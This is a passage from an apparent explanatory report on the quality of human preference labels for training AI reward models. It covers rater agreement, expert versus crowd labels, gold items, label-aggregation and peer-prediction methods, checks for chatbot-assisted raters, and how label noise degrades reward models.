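The accuracy formula may explain why. If the researchers are right on 83% of items, someone who agrees with them only 65% of the time would still be right on about 73%. That person's labels are informative, so discarding them leaves the model with less to learn from. However, OpenAI had already dismissed its lowest performers, so the result doesn't justify keeping people who click at random.

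### Experts and the crowd

Buyers who pay more for experts presumably expect their labels to differ from those of crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested how much they differ using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

Few public datasets allow such a test. In PRISM, only one participant rated each conversation, and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores with no record of who gave them.

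The two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref had assumed that raters within each group did not vary. This looks much worse than OpenAI's figures, but a tie seems to count as a third label here, and people guessing evenly among three labels would agree only a third of the time. On that assumption, the experts' kappa would be about 0.25, close to the figure for Anthropic's raters and researchers.

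With two raters in each group, any disagreement leaves the group without a majority, so the results depend heavily on how the analyst resolves splits. Jha tried several rules. Experts and crowd named opposite winners on 2.5% of items when every split counted as a tie, and on 29.8% when splits went to whichever answer came first.

The main analysis avoids this problem by keeping only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Expert and crowd labels differed on 23.6% of these items. The groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, and on 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, since items on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest.

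Jha also examined human judgements from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test for which both its creators and a group of recruited experts rated items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

It is less clear that expertise explains the reversals. Two pairs of raters from the same pool would also disagree sometimes. If every rater were right 83% of the time and made independent mistakes, two unanimous pairs would name opposite winners on about 8% of items, not far below 9.2%. Jha does not report such a baseline, but an analyst could get one from MultiPref by putting one expert and one crowdworker in each pair and counting the reversals again. Without that comparison, the 9.2% shows that a different set of raters would have produced different labels, but not that experts judge differently from the crowd.

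Expert and crowd labels also differed about as often when one model was much better than the other as when the two were closely matched. Jha sorted the comparisons into three groups by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. Using a tie-breaking rule on the full dataset, the labels differed on 48% of comparisons between the closest models and 51% of those between the most unequal ones. This may be partly because a much better model can still give a mediocre answer to a particular prompt.

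Jha ranked the six models using the experts' labels and then the crowd's, and got the same order. The crowd's reversals of expert choices went in both directions and largely cancelled out. If the crowd switches 50 items in a model's favour and 48 against it, the model's share of wins hardly changes.

Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Switching from experts to crowd typically moved a model's share of wins by about two percentage points, and one neighbouring pair of models, only 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly redrew the items at random, at least one of the six models changed position in 28% of the draws. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of at least one change rises to 86%, and with twenty it is almost certain. These estimates are based on the spread among only six models, but the reasoning is sound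 because more models in the same range must be closer together.

Jha then had three AI models judge a sample of the same comparisons. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. An AI judge's reported agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. One possible reason for the gap is that the models were trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data their makers had used.

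This last result is the least certain. The three differences come only from items on which each judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places, which excludes the 24% to 45% of items on which the judges reversed their verdicts. On the main measure, which Jha chose in advance and which covers all items, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error reaches zero. An earlier run of one judge on half as many items also showed no clear effect.

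Jha deserves credit for disclosing all of this. But *Whose Gold?* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who plans to release the code only after a journal or conference accepts the paper, so others still need to check the figures.

A German study had results more favourable to crowd raters, although it did not collect preferences. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six German speakers from Prolific judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who had not seen their answers then labelled 120 of the comments and agreed with the Prolific majority on 88.3%, with a kappa of 0.73. Where the Prolific raters were unanimous, the expert agreed with them on 96.3%.

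The expert agreed more with the raters' majority label than with individual raters, with whom the average kappa was 0.65. The raters' average kappa with each other was only 0.47, but that figure covers all 1,200 comments that several people had labelled, so the two are not strictly comparable. A buyer who collected one label per comment from this group would have got labels noticeably less like the expert's than a buyer who collected three or six.

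The study used only one expert, and with 120 comments the true match rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 93%. The raters had passed a qualification test and applied the same written definition as the expert. Raters have more room to disagree when they choose the better of two long answers. The study is good evidence that a small, selected group from a recruited panel can reproduce an expert's use of a clear rule. It is much weaker evidence that the group could replace a doctor comparing two treatment plans, where the difficulty is knowing the facts.

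### When the same rater answers twice

All of these figures compare different people. To understand why raters disagree, a buyer also needs to know how often each rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again. If raters agree with each other 72% of the time and repeat their own choices only 72% of the time, they may have no lasting differences. If they repeat their own choices 95% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

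In OConnell's dating-app study, which asked for a simple two-way judgement, a third of the remaining Prolific participants contradicted themselves on at least one of the two repeated pictures. That means participants gave the same answer roughly 82% of the time when a picture was repeated.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the labels used in RLHF do not reflect settled preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Other people form a preference only when asked, so it depends on what comes to mind at that moment.

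Ghafouri's team looked for this in AI data by finding cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, where participants scored replies from 0 to 100, they found 683 such pairs. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). The team then looked more closely at 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user said hello and the model offered to help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

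Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 pairs and formed one on the spot in 14. The distinction seems reasonable, since people are unlikely to have strong feelings about a greeting, whereas a neutral answer about a celebrity can look either balanced or evasive. But they selected the 44 pairs because the scores were inconsistent, so these cases do not show how common either problem is.

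Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The 0 looks more like a slip or a misreading than a considered view, although Ghafouri's team attribute it to the wording.

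A developer who removes inconsistent raters can change which prompts the majority judges harmful. PluriHarms reports that doing so reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. If the inconsistency were merely random, removing those raters should not shift the scores so far in one direction.

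However, the scale may explain part of this. A rater who gives 100 to everything is always consistent, and one whose ratings are mostly between 90 and 100 will rarely contradict themselves by 15 points. Raters who use the middle of the scale have more room to do so. Filtering for consistency may therefore have selected severe raters as well as careful ones, much as a screening test can select people who share the researchers' tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

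It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to preference labels. Choosing between two answers is easier to repeat than giving a score out of 100, and someone whose score for a reply falls from 87 to 54 may still prefer it to the alternative both times. Ziegler's team tried ratings from 1 to 10 and abandoned them, partly because the scores drifted over time and good raters used the scale differently. Ghafouri's team accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about politics, harm and emotional support, where the choices are closer.

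An inconsistent rater can still supply useful labels. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent. That person would repeat a choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and would look unreliable in any consistency test.

### High agreement on the wrong thing, and honest disagreement

Raters can agree with each other because they take the same shortcut. In OpenAI's 2019 summarisation work, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and raters preferred these copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were looking for copied text as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate. On the Reddit posts, the raters agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. The eight-point gap is somewhat larger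 than its margin of error, and a shared shortcut would produce a gap in that direction. Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that the raters considered the summaries good but the researchers considered them fairly poor.

More labels would not have solved this problem, since a majority using the same shortcut will reach the same verdict with greater confidence. Tests of self-consistency would not have revealed it either. Ghafouri's team give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own reading consistently for months. A buyer is more likely to find the difference by asking them to explain a few choices.

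Raters can also disagree often without being careless. Stiennon's researchers had designed the task and wanted the project to succeed, yet they agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons. It would be unfair to call a hired rater careless for doing no better on the same material. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of them had presumably missed a detail that a colleague pointed out, but people also give way in discussion, so the rise does not prove that their final choices were right.

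Raters sometimes disagree because of how the question is posed. In a pilot for the German study, raters answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then split it into two questions, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement in a later pilot with this version was 0.49, though the two pilots used different statistics, so the figures are only roughly comparable. With the questions separated, raters agreed more about what a comment referred to than about whether it was hostile.

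Ziegler's team proposed a similar remedy for summaries, which is to ask raters to describe what is wrong with each one instead of asking which is best. Two raters may disagree about which fault is most serious, but each can usually recognise that the other has found a real one.

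## How the quality of labels is checked

An agreement rate describes a group of raters, but a buyer also has to decide which raters' labels to keep and who should get more work, often while the project is still running. This requires comparing each rater's labels with something, such as an answer settled in advance, an expert's opinion, the rater's own earlier choice or the choices of other raters.

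### Gold items

A gold item is a task with an answer settled in advance, hidden among real tasks to test the rater. Ziegler and colleagues describe how Scale AI used gold items in OpenAI's 2019 project, one of the earliest to train a language model on human preferences. OpenAI gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, who then labeled a large set of model outputs. When several of them picked the same answer, Scale kept that item as a gold item.

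Scale then mixed these items into the work it sent to freelancers and kept a running estimate of each person's reliability. The share of test items a freelancer received depended partly on how confident Scale was in that person. Scale removed freelancers who did badly.

How much a gold score reveals depends on how clear the items are. Suppose a rater gets 6 out of 10 right when each item has two possible answers, and the buyer believes that 20% of raters are guessing. A guesser has a 20.5% chance of getting exactly six right. If careful raters get 95% of the items right, they score exactly six only about 0.1% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the sizes of the two groups:

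P(guessing, given 6 out of 10) = (0.2 × 0.205) / (0.2 × 0.205 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

Suppose the items are ambiguous, so careful raters get only 85% right. About 4% of them will score exactly six, and the chance that this rater was guessing falls to about 56%. A buyer who dismissed everyone with six or fewer would lose 5% of the careful raters and keep 17% of the guessers. A longer test helps, since a score of 12 out of 20 on the same kind of item would put the chance of guessing at about 87%.

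OpenAI's items were more ambiguous, and even its own researchers often disagreed about them. This made it hard for Scale to tell a poor rater from an honest one with a different view. Keeping only the items on which trusted raters agreed reduces this problem, but it also makes the test easier than the actual labeling. A rater who reads the obvious comparisons but guesses on the close ones could still pass.

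Gold items also miss any fault shared by the people who wrote the answers. OpenAI's instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so the trusted raters could have looked for copied sentences themselves when they wrote the test answers. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect this habit because the project moved quickly.

New labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so the reward model might already have been trained on a poor rater's labels by the time Scale identified that person. Problems were often found only after a training run had finished. OpenAI planned to collect labels in batches in future, which would leave time to check each batch before using it.

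Raters can also learn to recognise gold items. Scale's gold items came from the original model and at first looked just like the real work. Training then changed the model's style, so newer real items no longer looked like the gold ones. A rater who noticed could have worked carefully only on the gold items.

Checking also means that some labels are never used for training. OpenAI's reported totals leave out answers to gold items and the work of dismissed raters. In a short project, these could easily outnumber the training labels, although a supplier can spread the checking over several projects by keeping good raters.

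### Spot checks and repeated items

A buyer who has no gold items can ask an expert to relabel a sample of each rater's work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how large that sample would have to be. They assume that a rater judges some share of the items carefully and labels the rest at random. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 items per rater to tell full attention from partial attention with reasonable confidence, even under ideal conditions. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

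Samples have to be large to distinguish careless raters from attentive ones. Suppose an attentive rater agrees with the expert on 72% of items. A rater who tosses a coin on one item in five but is equally attentive on the rest will agree on 67.6% (0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 50%). With 100 checked items, the standard error of each rater's score is about 4.5 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap between them.

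Checking a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean relabelling several hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to do this could have them label the data instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

They recommend showing raters some comparisons twice instead. If attentive raters repeat their own choices 99% of the time, a rater who chooses at random on one item in five will repeat about 89% of them. That gap is more than twice the gap in the expert check, and the repeat check doesn't penalise raters for unusual tastes.

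But attentive raters may be less consistent than this. In OConnell's dating-app study, participants gave the same answer to a repeated picture about 82% of the time. If attentive raters are only that consistent, the gap shrinks to 6.4 points. The advantage would disappear if they repeated their choices no more often than they agreed with the expert. This could happen with very close comparisons, where expert checks also work worst.

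Repeating items also fails to catch raters who use the same shortcut each time. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass, and so will one who recognises the repeats and remembers what they clicked. Swapping the order of the two answers the second time will at least catch someone who always clicks on the left.

Gold items and repeats don't work well for ordinary users, whom ChatGPT sometimes asks to choose between two replies, because a company does not control what its users ask and cannot make them answer again. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two replies with models of different strength. If careful judges prefer the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, an attentive user should choose it about 70% of the time and a random clicker about 50%. An algorithm then estimates how attentive each user is, and the company trains only on labels from the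 attentive ones.

The estimate depends on knowing how often the stronger model writes the better reply. A user who picks its reply 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if that reply is better on 60% of the user's prompts, or guessing on four prompts out of five, if it is always better. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate how often it is better, but with 50 labels the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points. Their main analysis also assumes that the stronger model has the same advantage with every user, so someone who prefers the weaker model's style will look careless.

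Cai and Li report that filtering users this way improved the models they trained. A buyer could use the same design with paid raters from any source, since it requires no extra labels from them.

### Combining overlapping labels

When several people label the same items, a buyer can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing the right answers. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It gives more weight to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes, whereas a majority vote, such as the one Stiennon's team took among three raters, counts everyone equally.

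Suppose raters A, B and C each judge the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 60 of them. A is the odd one out on 5, B on 10 and C on 25. A simplified version of the algorithm, with one accuracy figure per rater, works as follows:

1. Treat the majority vote as the right answer for now. A matches it on 95 items, B on 90 and C on 75.
2. Turn each rater's accuracy, p, into a weight, ln(p/(1 − p)). A's vote gets a weight of 2.9, B's 2.2 and C's 1.1.
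3. Use the weights to work out how likely each answer is to be right. On the five items where A stands alone, B and C have a combined weight of 3.3, so they still win, but the probability that they are right is only 59%.
4. Estimate everyone's accuracy again using these probabilities in place of the majority vote, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

Within a few rounds, A's vote outweighs the other two. The estimates settle at about 98% accuracy for A, 86% for B and 71% for C, and A now has a 79% chance of being right on each of the five disputed items. The reversal makes sense because B and C disagree with each other on 35 of the 100 comparisons, and two people who make that many mistakes will sometimes make the same one.

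The full version estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can account for a rater who catches nearly every harmful reply but also marks many harmless ones as harmful.

All of this assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose B and C never read the answers and always choose the longer one, while A reads everything and is always right. If the longer answer is better in 60 of the 100 comparisons, the majority vote picks it in all 100. B and C get perfect scores, while A, the only careful rater, gets 60%, which looks barely better than guessing. Repeating the steps does not correct this, and the final labels are wrong on 40 items. A few gold items where the shorter answer is correct would reveal the problem.

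Like a majority vote, the algorithm treats a minority taste as an error. It also needs enough queries that several raters have answered. In its 2019 project, OpenAI had 5% of the queries answered by five raters each. That may be enough to estimate how reliable the busiest raters are, but it can't correct individual labels in the other 95%.

### Timing, typing and mouse movements

Other checks are based on how the rater produced the answer, not on the answer itself. The simplest is to measure how long the rater took. A prompt and two replies totaling 650 words take about two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so someone who chooses after 20 seconds has probably not read them in full. But a slow response is little evidence of careful reading, because the rater may have taken a break or been waiting for a chatbot to choose.

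If the task asks for a written reason, the page can also record keystrokes, pasted text and switches to other browser tabs. Prolific's check for chatbot-written text examines more than 15 such behaviours. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, 98.7% of the answers the check flagged were AI-assisted, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers.

The first figure would be lower where cheating is rare. Sehgal's team found that, on average, 1% of submissions of all kinds were AI-assisted. If that rate held for written answers, the check would flag at most 100 assisted answers and about 59 honest ones out of 10,000. More than a third of the flagged raters would be innocent, so it would be reasonable to look more closely at flagged raters' work, but not to dismiss them because of one flag.

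In the pilot where Prolific's bot check made no mistakes, Gordon also tried other methods on the same people and AI agents. Most of these can be used when a rater only has to click, and their results varied widely:

| Method | Agents caught | People correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Risk score from reCAPTCHA, a common website bot filter | 96% | 93% |
| Visual illusions that mislead AI systems | 100% | 71% |
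| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 85% |

People moved the mouse about 85 times per page, compared with 6 to 10 times for most agents. Gordon warns that the mouse-tracking cut-offs probably need adjusting for every survey. This should be less of a problem for preference labelling, because raters see the same page layout thousands of times and the buyer would only have to set the cut-offs once. But an agent's designer could presumably add random mouse movements.

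Attention checks did badly because agents follow simple instructions well. A buyer who screened raters only with attention checks would have accepted about two-thirds of the agents and rejected one in seven people.

None of these methods will reliably catch a rater who photographs the screen, asks a chatbot on their phone which answer is better, and clicks the one it picks. The mouse movements are human, and the rater never pastes anything or leaves the page.

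### Written reasons and second reviewers

When raters explain their choices, a reviewer can judge the explanation as well as the choice. If a rater prefers a summary because it is short, and the instructions asked for completeness, the reviewer can see that the rater has misunderstood the task. But Xu and Malkin's survey suggests that a rater can choose carelessly and still write a good explanation.

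A specific criticism is easier to check than an overall preference. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had raters point out flaws in summaries and, in a separate task, judge whether a model's criticism was valid and helpful. One criticism was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting was a video game. A second person can confirm this by reading the story, without deciding how much the omission matters.

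Raters who saw criticisms written by a model found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. They were also 50% more likely to find the planted flaw in deliberately misleading summaries written by people. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model's suggestions, so the method depends on raters rejecting bad suggestions.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working without language models produced worse preference data than people and models together, particularly on objective tasks. Models with tools can check a calculation or run code faster than most raters. But the researchers found strong biases that differed from model to model when they inspected the models' early labels, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

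Unlike a rater's secret use of a chatbot, this kind of assistance lets the buyer choose the model, know which labels it influenced and measure its effect by having some raters work without it.

A second reviewer who sees the first rater's choice may simply approve it, especially if disagreeing means writing an explanation. Hiding the first choice avoids this, but the review is then effectively a second label, which has to be reconciled with the first when they disagree. Reviewers who learned the task from the same guidelines may also share the first rater's misunderstandings.

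### What each source lets a buyer check

On MTurk, buyers had to design and run most checks themselves, as they still do for an ordinary study on Prolific. An expert network does much of this work for buyers, but they see much less of the process. Ziegler and colleagues note that Scale's customers did not see the details of its quality control, including the extra labels it needed.

| Check | Crowdsourcing marketplace (MTurk, until 2026) | Expert network | Recruited panel |
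|---|---|---|---|
| Gold or repeated items | The buyer could add them to its tasks | The network may run its own; the buyer can hide more among the items it sends | The buyer can add them to its study |
| Overlapping labels | The buyer could pay several workers to do the same task | The contract has to provide for them | The buyer can show an item to several participants |
| Records of typing and mouse movements | The buyer's own web page could collect them | The network may collect them; access depends on the contract | The buyer's own page can collect them, and Prolific offers its checks for studies built in Qualtrics |
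| Second review | The buyer had to organise it | The network can supply reviewers | The buyer organises it or pays for a managed service |

Repeated items and Dawid-Skene both require the buyer to know which labels came from the same person. MTurk and Prolific supply a pseudonymous ID for each rater. A buyer who uses an expert network should ask for these IDs in the contract. Without them, the buyer can find bad labels but can't trace them to a rater and check that rater's other work. The buyer should also ask for the labels that the network discarded, or at least how many there were, because a clean final batch could come from careful raters or from careless ones whose worst work the network removed.

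### Peer prediction

All the checks so far are meant to detect bad raters. Peer prediction is instead a family of payment rules designed to make honest answers pay best, even when nobody knows the right answer. Simply paying raters for agreeing with each other would encourage them to give the most common answer. If only 5% of messages are toxic, for example, two raters who mark everything "not toxic" will always agree.

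The correlated agreement mechanism removes this reward. For two-way choices, it scores a pair of raters as follows:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

The buyer calculates the second term by checking how often one rater's answer to an item matches the other rater's answer to a different item. Two raters who always pick the first answer agree 100% of the time on both the same item and different items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two raters who toss coins earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two honest raters who agree on 73% of items and each pick the first answer half the time earn 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. The score is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, used as a payment.

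Careless raters can still score well if their shortcut depends on the item. Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is listed first in half of the items. They agree on every item but on only half of the pairs of different items, so they score 0.50, more than twice as much as the honest pair. Two raters who copy identical verdicts from the same chatbot would score just as much.

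*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the mechanism to deal with copying. The buyer asks a chatbot to label the same comparisons and groups them by its answers. The buyer then calculates the score within each group and takes a weighted average. The result measures how much the raters' answers have in common beyond what the chatbot's answers explain.

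Suppose the chatbot picks the first answer on half of the items. Two raters who copy it always pick the first answer on these items, so they agree 100% of the time both on the same item and across different items, and their score falls from 0.50 to 0. Suppose honest raters each pick the first answer on 70% of these items and still agree with each other on 73%. Across different items they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which leaves a score of 0.15 (0.73 − 0.58). The result is the same for the other half of the items, with the positions reversed. The honest raters lose part of their reward because they often agree with the chatbot, but they now earn more than the copiers.

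In practice, a chatbot may answer differently when asked the same question again, and raters may use a different model from the buyer's. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider two sets of assumptions. Under the stronger set, once the buyer knows its own chatbot's answer, a copier's answer adds almost no information about the truth or about other copiers' answers. If this holds, no way of cheating earns noticeably more than honesty, even for a rater who does the work and then blends their own view with the chatbot's.

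The weaker set requires only that, after allowing for the buyer's chatbot, honest raters have more in common with each other than copiers have with each other or with honest raters. It protects against simple cheating, in which a rater does some items honestly and guesses or copies the rest.

The researchers tested both sets of assumptions with five language models and two collections of human labels: MTurk workers' judgements of toxic comments and the MultiPref comparisons that Jha later studied. The stronger assumptions generally failed. Even two runs of the same model shared something that a third run did not explain. The weaker assumptions generally held, but only when the buyer used the same model as the cheating raters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that buyers who don't know which chatbot raters are using calculate the score with several likely models and keep the lowest result.

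They then replaced some of the human raters with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. The test was whether each method would score a real rater above a cheat. A method that always did so would get 1, and one that ranked them at random would get 0.5:

| Method, tested on MultiPref | Average result | Result in a bad case (10th percentile) |
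|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with other raters | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement, allowing for the chatbot | 0.85 | 0.77 |

A result below 0.5 means the method tended to rank cheats above real raters, so a buyer who relied on it would have dismissed the wrong people. Dawid-Skene performed well when few raters copied the chatbot and got worse as their number grew. In the toxicity data, the new method averaged 0.91 and ordinary correlated agreement averaged 0.89, a much smaller gap. Dawid-Skene can do better when the cheats guess or each use a different chatbot, because their answers then stand out from everyone else's.

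In most of the tests, having the chatbot label half of the items was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

These results are promising, but the cheats were simulated and the buyer used the same model as the cheats. A real rater might switch between chatbots or copy a chatbot's answers only on difficult items. The comparison also counts every original rater as honest. Some may not have been, which could make any of the methods look worse than it is.

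The new score is also unfair to some honest raters. A careful rater whose tastes match the chatbot's earns close to nothing, because their answers look copied. Like all versions of peer prediction, it also rewards raters for having something in common with their peers, so someone with a sincere minority taste will earn less than someone who shares the majority's. A developer that recruited a varied panel to hear from minorities should not pay its members this way.

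The method would also miss our two labelers who pick the longer answer, unless the chatbot preferred longer answers too. In principle, the buyer could sort the comparisons by which answer is longer, just as Zhang and colleagues sort them by the chatbot's choice, but the buyer would have to suspect the shortcut first.

### Bonus contracts

Buyers can use any of these scores to set pay. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. A bonus contract pays a base rate plus a fixed sum for passing a check, such as $50 for matching at least 45 of 50 repeated choices. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, such as $1 for each match.

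A weakness of the bonus contract is that it gives raters no reason to work harder if they are sure they will reach 45 or sure they will miss it. Raters who score 44 and 45 are probably about equally careful, but the one who scores 45 earns $50 more.

Liu and colleagues measure how far each contract falls short of an ideal in which the buyer can see exactly how careful the rater is. When the number of checked items, n, is large, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the best linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract. Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the linear contract's shortfall to a quarter, but the bonus contract's only to a little under half. No other type of contract reduces the shortfall at a faster rate than a linear one.

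This result applies to large numbers of checks and doesn't show which contract is better with 20 checks. It also assumes that raters dislike uncertain pay, so the buyer has to compensate them for the risk of losing money because of an unlucky check. If raters cared only about their average earnings, a suitable linear contract would reach the ideal however noisy the checks were. That assumption seems realistic for people who rely on the income.

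Liu and colleagues support their proofs with calculations based on existing preference datasets and assumed costs of effort. It is harder to predict how paid raters would respond, because the model allows only one kind of carelessness, choosing by coin toss. If a buyer pays $1 for each repeated choice that matches, a rater can earn the full $50 by always choosing the longer answer. Raters who consider every comparison afresh will sometimes change their minds and earn less. The contract could therefore encourage consistent shortcuts, which repeated items can't detect. A buyer who uses such a contract should base part of the pay on gold items chosen to expose these shortcuts.

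A bonus also gives raters no reason to be careful if everyone gets it. This is a risk when buyers approve work as readily as the researchers in Sehgal's Prolific records did.

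## What rater error does to the reward model

Some wrong labels will get past any of these checks. How much they harm the reward model depends partly on their number, but more on whether they err in the same direction.

### Random error

Imagine a reward model learning whether a worked example improves an explanation. The answer with the example really is better in a share p of comparisons, and raters who never slipped would choose it that often. Real raters flip a share ε of their labels at random, by misclicking or losing concentration. They choose the answer with the example either when it is better and they label correctly, or when it is worse and they slip:

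observed preference = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.55, a pool that flips one label in ten will choose the answer with the example 54% of the time, and a pool that flips one in four will choose it 52.5% of the time. Both figures are above half, so either pool will eventually teach the reward model the right lesson. But random flips shrink the lean by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and halving a lean quadruples the number of labels it takes to detect it. For the lean to reach twice its standard error takes about 400 perfect labels, 625 from the first pool or 1,600 from the second. Near an even choice, therefore:

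information in a label, relative to a perfect one = (1 − 2ε)²

This gives 0.64 for ε = 0.10 and 0.25 for ε = 0.25. The noisier pool needs about 2.6 times as many labels (0.64/0.25), so it saves money only if each label costs less than about 39% of the price of a label from the cleaner pool. A rater who guesses on one comparison in five flips one label in ten, because half of the guesses are right.

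The formula also connects the information in a label to Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters corrected for chance. If every comparison has a right answer, each position holds the better response half the time, and two raters flip labels independently at the same rate ε, their kappa is exactly (1 − 2ε)². On those assumptions, WebGPT's kappa of about 0.46 means that each label held slightly less than half the information of a perfect one.

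A developer who knows which rater supplied each label can reduce the harm from rater error during training. *REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method for language models that treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. The method estimates how much each rater guesses, so that labels from raters who guess a lot have little effect. Like the Dawid-Skene algorithm, it does this without an answer key.

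### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can test the effect of random error by deliberately corrupting a dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the winner and loser in 30% of the comparisons in four public datasets. Reward models trained on the altered data kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. For a model whose best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

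*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results on RewardBench, a standard test in which the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. Average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary, so that roughly a quarter were wrong. Accuracy was 53.2% when all the labels were arbitrary.

Accuracy measures only which answer gets the higher reward, so it doesn't show much of the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Flipping 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a small model, and when 33% were flipped for a larger one. The formula for observed preference predicts that the gap between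 two closely matched answers will halve at 25%, which is roughly in line with these results.

Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used each reward model to select the answer it scored highest. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selected answers improved on a random choice, and at 50% they did not improve at all. Yet every reward model gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think that training was going well. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on unflipped labels rather than with human raters, so the experiment shows how far the other models departed from that model but not how much users would have noticed.

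Random error can also make the reward model more dependent on superficial features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped. Those flipped labels no longer contained any information about quality, but the model still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

Even the original labels contain errors, though nobody knows how many. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, while *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to flag 25% of them as suspect. If the errors were random, a label would carry about 5% as much information as a perfect one at a 39% error rate, and 25% as much at a 25% error rate. In *RLTHF*, a language model trained with the suspect labels reversed improved more than one trained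 on the original labels, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But some of the reversed labels may have been sincere minority preferences that the reward model had not learned.

### Mistakes on close comparisons

Raters flip labels more often on some comparisons than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on the content and on how the two answers compare. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that when answer quality follows a bell curve, doubling its variance raises the share of correct labels from about 73% to 78%. A large enough improvement in the raters' ability has the same effect. A buyer who cannot afford better raters can therefore get more accurate labels by showing the current ones answers that differ more in quality.

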